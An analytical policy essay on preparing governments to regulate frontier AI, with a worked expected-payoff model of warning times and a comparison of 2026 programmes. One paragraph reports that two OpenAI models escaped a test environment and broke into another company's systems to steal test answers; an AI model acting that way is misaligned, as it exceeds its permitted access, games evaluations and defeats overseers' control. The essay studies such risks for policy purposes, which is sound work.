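A legislature can also let an agency update a law's definitions. A California bill known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much sooner.

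Agencies can be slow too. Fatima Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. She also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the most about the technology. Public consultation limits that influence but takes time. A legislature could avoid some of the delay by writing a provisional definition into the law that applies until the agency replaces it.

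### How early a warning has to come

Preparation is useful only if the government can act after the first clear warning and before the harm becomes irreversible. The invented payoffs used earlier can illustrate how much this matters, assuming a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. Without a limit, the technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. With a limit, it is worth 70 if safe and −50 if dangerous.

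Imposing the limit at once gives an expected payoff of 58. If the government waits for a warning, and has a chance q of imposing the limit in time, the expected payoff is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × [50q + 1,000(1 − q)] = −10 + 95q

Waiting is therefore better only if q is above about 72 percent. The table shows q and the expected payoff in two cases. In the first, the warning comes anywhere from 0 to 36 months before the harm becomes irreversible, with every length equally likely. In the second, it comes 0 to 9 months before.

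| What the government has prepared | Time needed to impose the limit | Warning of 0 to 36 months | Warning of 0 to 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it needs a new law | 24 months | 33%, payoff 22 | 0%, payoff −10 |
| An expert agency with legal authority | 6 months | 83%, payoff 69 | 33%, payoff 22 |
| A trigger already in law | 1 month | 97%, payoff 82 | 89%, payoff 74 |

With long warnings, a government that has an expert agency does better by waiting than by imposing the limit at once. With short warnings, it should wait only if the trigger for the limit is already in law. Even then, false alarms could remove most of the advantage of waiting. If the trigger wrongly imposed the limit on half of all safe technologies, the payoff would fall from 74 to 61.

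If the loss were 1,000,000, as in the earlier extinction example, instead of 1,000, waiting would be better only if the government could act in time in at least about 99.97 percent of dangerous cases. Preparation would still be extremely valuable, but it would no longer justify waiting.

Delay matters more when a technology is advancing quickly. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If that continued and a law took two years to pass after a warning, AI could by then complete tasks about 11 times as long as when the warning came.

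### What the laboratory employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that research. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

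The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It also didn't describe the tools, specify when governments should use them, or mention extinction. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, argues that this vagueness was deliberate and useful, because people could sign without agreeing about how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of MIRI considered the letter progress but too soft, and would have said that society may need the option to stop.

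The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

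By one early count, the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but so few employees signed that it is little guide to what most of them think.

### What each programme would let a government do

IFP responded to the letter with 23 recommendations. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and five colleagues at IFP give a shorter account of the same programme in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and placing some of its staff inside AI companies. CAISI would also set thresholds for dangerous automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move people and computing power into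 safety research, defences or serving customers.

Other programmes from 2026 differ most over whether the government could stop a model.

| Programme | What the government could do | Could it stop a model? | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's 23 recommendations | Place experts in companies and set risk thresholds | It would gain no direct power to do so | Still proposals, though bills in Congress include some of the reporting duties |
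| OpenAI's framework, June | Test frontier models before release | No, and a company could release its model if the test ran late | Still a proposal |
| Amodei's essay, June | Require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research | Yes, if the risk was unacceptable | Anthropic's later draft bill is weaker |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Set standards for outside evaluators and receive confidential risk reports | More easily than under Anthropic's draft | Before Congress in October |
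| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Receive warnings from outside evaluators | Only by persuading a federal court | Anthropic has promised to revise it |

OpenAI's framework would make the strength of the rule depend on CAISI's budget. If CAISI could finish only three of five evaluations by the deadline, the other two models could go on sale without being evaluated. The framework would also override state laws on frontier AI. Fatima Khan warns that Congress could override those laws long before CAISI had worked out how to measure the risks, leaving neither state rules nor a working federal system.

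In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that measures to keep options open were all that seemed possible a few years ago, but are no longer enough. He wants the government to treat AI models like airliners and block those that fail safety tests.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress four months later would make blocking a model much harder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to convince a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

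The word "imminent" could defeat the purpose of an early warning. In the example above, even an agency that needed only one month would be too late if a court made it wait until two weeks before the harm. The government would also have to prove that a disaster was close, even though experts cannot agree on how likely one is to happen at all.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators would need no licence, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim thinks the draft bill has better provisions on security and automated research than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also has an understandable reason to want a court involved, since the government suspended its models in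 June. The company has said it will rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

### Whether preparation really costs little

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. Their claim is convincing for basic reporting. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

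The cost to taxpayers would also be small compared with the possible harm. CAISI's $84 million a year would be worth paying if it cut the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster, like the one in the liability example, by 1 in 120,000. But a measure's value depends on the size of its effect and the chance that it makes things worse, so Winter and Bullock go too far when they suggest that a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify almost any expense.

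Some of IFP's measures could do that. IFP wants more electricity and data centres in the United States, and stricter controls on chip exports, which would reduce chipmakers' sales. It argues that a longer American lead would give the government more time to manage the risks. That may be right, but extra computing power could also make a later takeoff much faster, so a regulator who feared extinction might regret the new data centres.

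The biggest drawback of preparing without restricting is that people remain at risk in the meantime. In the example, even an expert agency warned well in advance fails to stop one dangerous technology in six.

### If governments misuse the new powers

Some critics would rather not give governments these powers. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, favours "soft law", informal and collaborative measures that people can change quickly. Rules written early can focus on the wrong things. Amodei says that when Anthropic set its own safety requirements in advance, some that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while the requirements missed some of the biggest risks.

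Winter and Bullock accept that a regulator given new powers may look for reasons to use them. Their best reply is that most of their measures help governments understand AI rather than control it, and that a badly informed government is more likely to overreact in a crisis. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 the Trump administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI with few rules and little transparency. The fear of arbitrary power is therefore realistic, but the lack of a dedicated AI law did not prevent the administration from using such power.

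Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government might use them against its opponents. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House would be a poor safeguard against its own abuses. Without those powers, however, an agency full of experts might discover a danger and then have to wait for a new law, unless Congress had already passed a trigger.

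A narrow emergency power might satisfy both concerns. For example, the agency could immediately stop a model that crossed a threshold written into law, but the order would lapse after 30 days unless a court upheld it.

### If the warning has already come

People who want immediate limits doubt there will be time to use any of this preparation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 statement signed by more than 50,000 people. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

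They can also argue that the warning has already arrived. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Winter and Bullock would regulate more strictly once the need became clear, but they don't specify what evidence would make it clear, so a government could keep preparing indefinitely.

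Companies may like the idea of building regulatory capacity before deciding how strictly to regulate. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) presents radical optionality as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. Bullock (2026) argues that companies would benefit from a capable regulator, because a sudden public demand for action might otherwise produce clumsy rules. Companies would benefit even more if preparation replaced limits altogether, though their support doesn't make the idea wrong.

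Winter and Bullock reply that a ban on frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want one should support preparation while they campaign for it. This is a good answer because a government would need inspectors and reliable information to enforce a ban. But their answer holds only if the preparatory law leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would override many state laws without letting a federal agency set standards, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

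### Defences that help against several dangers

A government can also invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. IFP recommends investing more in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and OpenAI's framework includes a similar plan. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of a virus whether it arose naturally, leaked from a laboratory or was designed with AI. A government could invest in it without knowing which of these was most likely, and people would benefit even if none of the worst threats proved real.

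Some defences need to reach a certain strength before they stop an outbreak. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. Halving transmission would reduce that number to 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing, but more slowly. Cutting transmission by more than two-thirds would bring the number below 1, and the outbreak would die out. Preventing extinction might take less, because protective equipment and isolated food supplies could keep some people alive even if the virus spread everywhere else.

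But defences may come too late. IFP warns that some dangers are "offense-dominant", meaning attackers can use new AI capabilities before anyone has developed or deployed a defence. Amodei thinks the worst biological risks may be especially hard to manage because attackers have a strong advantage.

Resilience is less reliable against a hostile AI, which could search for whatever the defenders had missed. If it had ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe, and defenders had a 90 percent chance of blocking each one, they would have only a 35 percent chance of blocking all ten. Even with a 99 percent chance of blocking each one, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeded.
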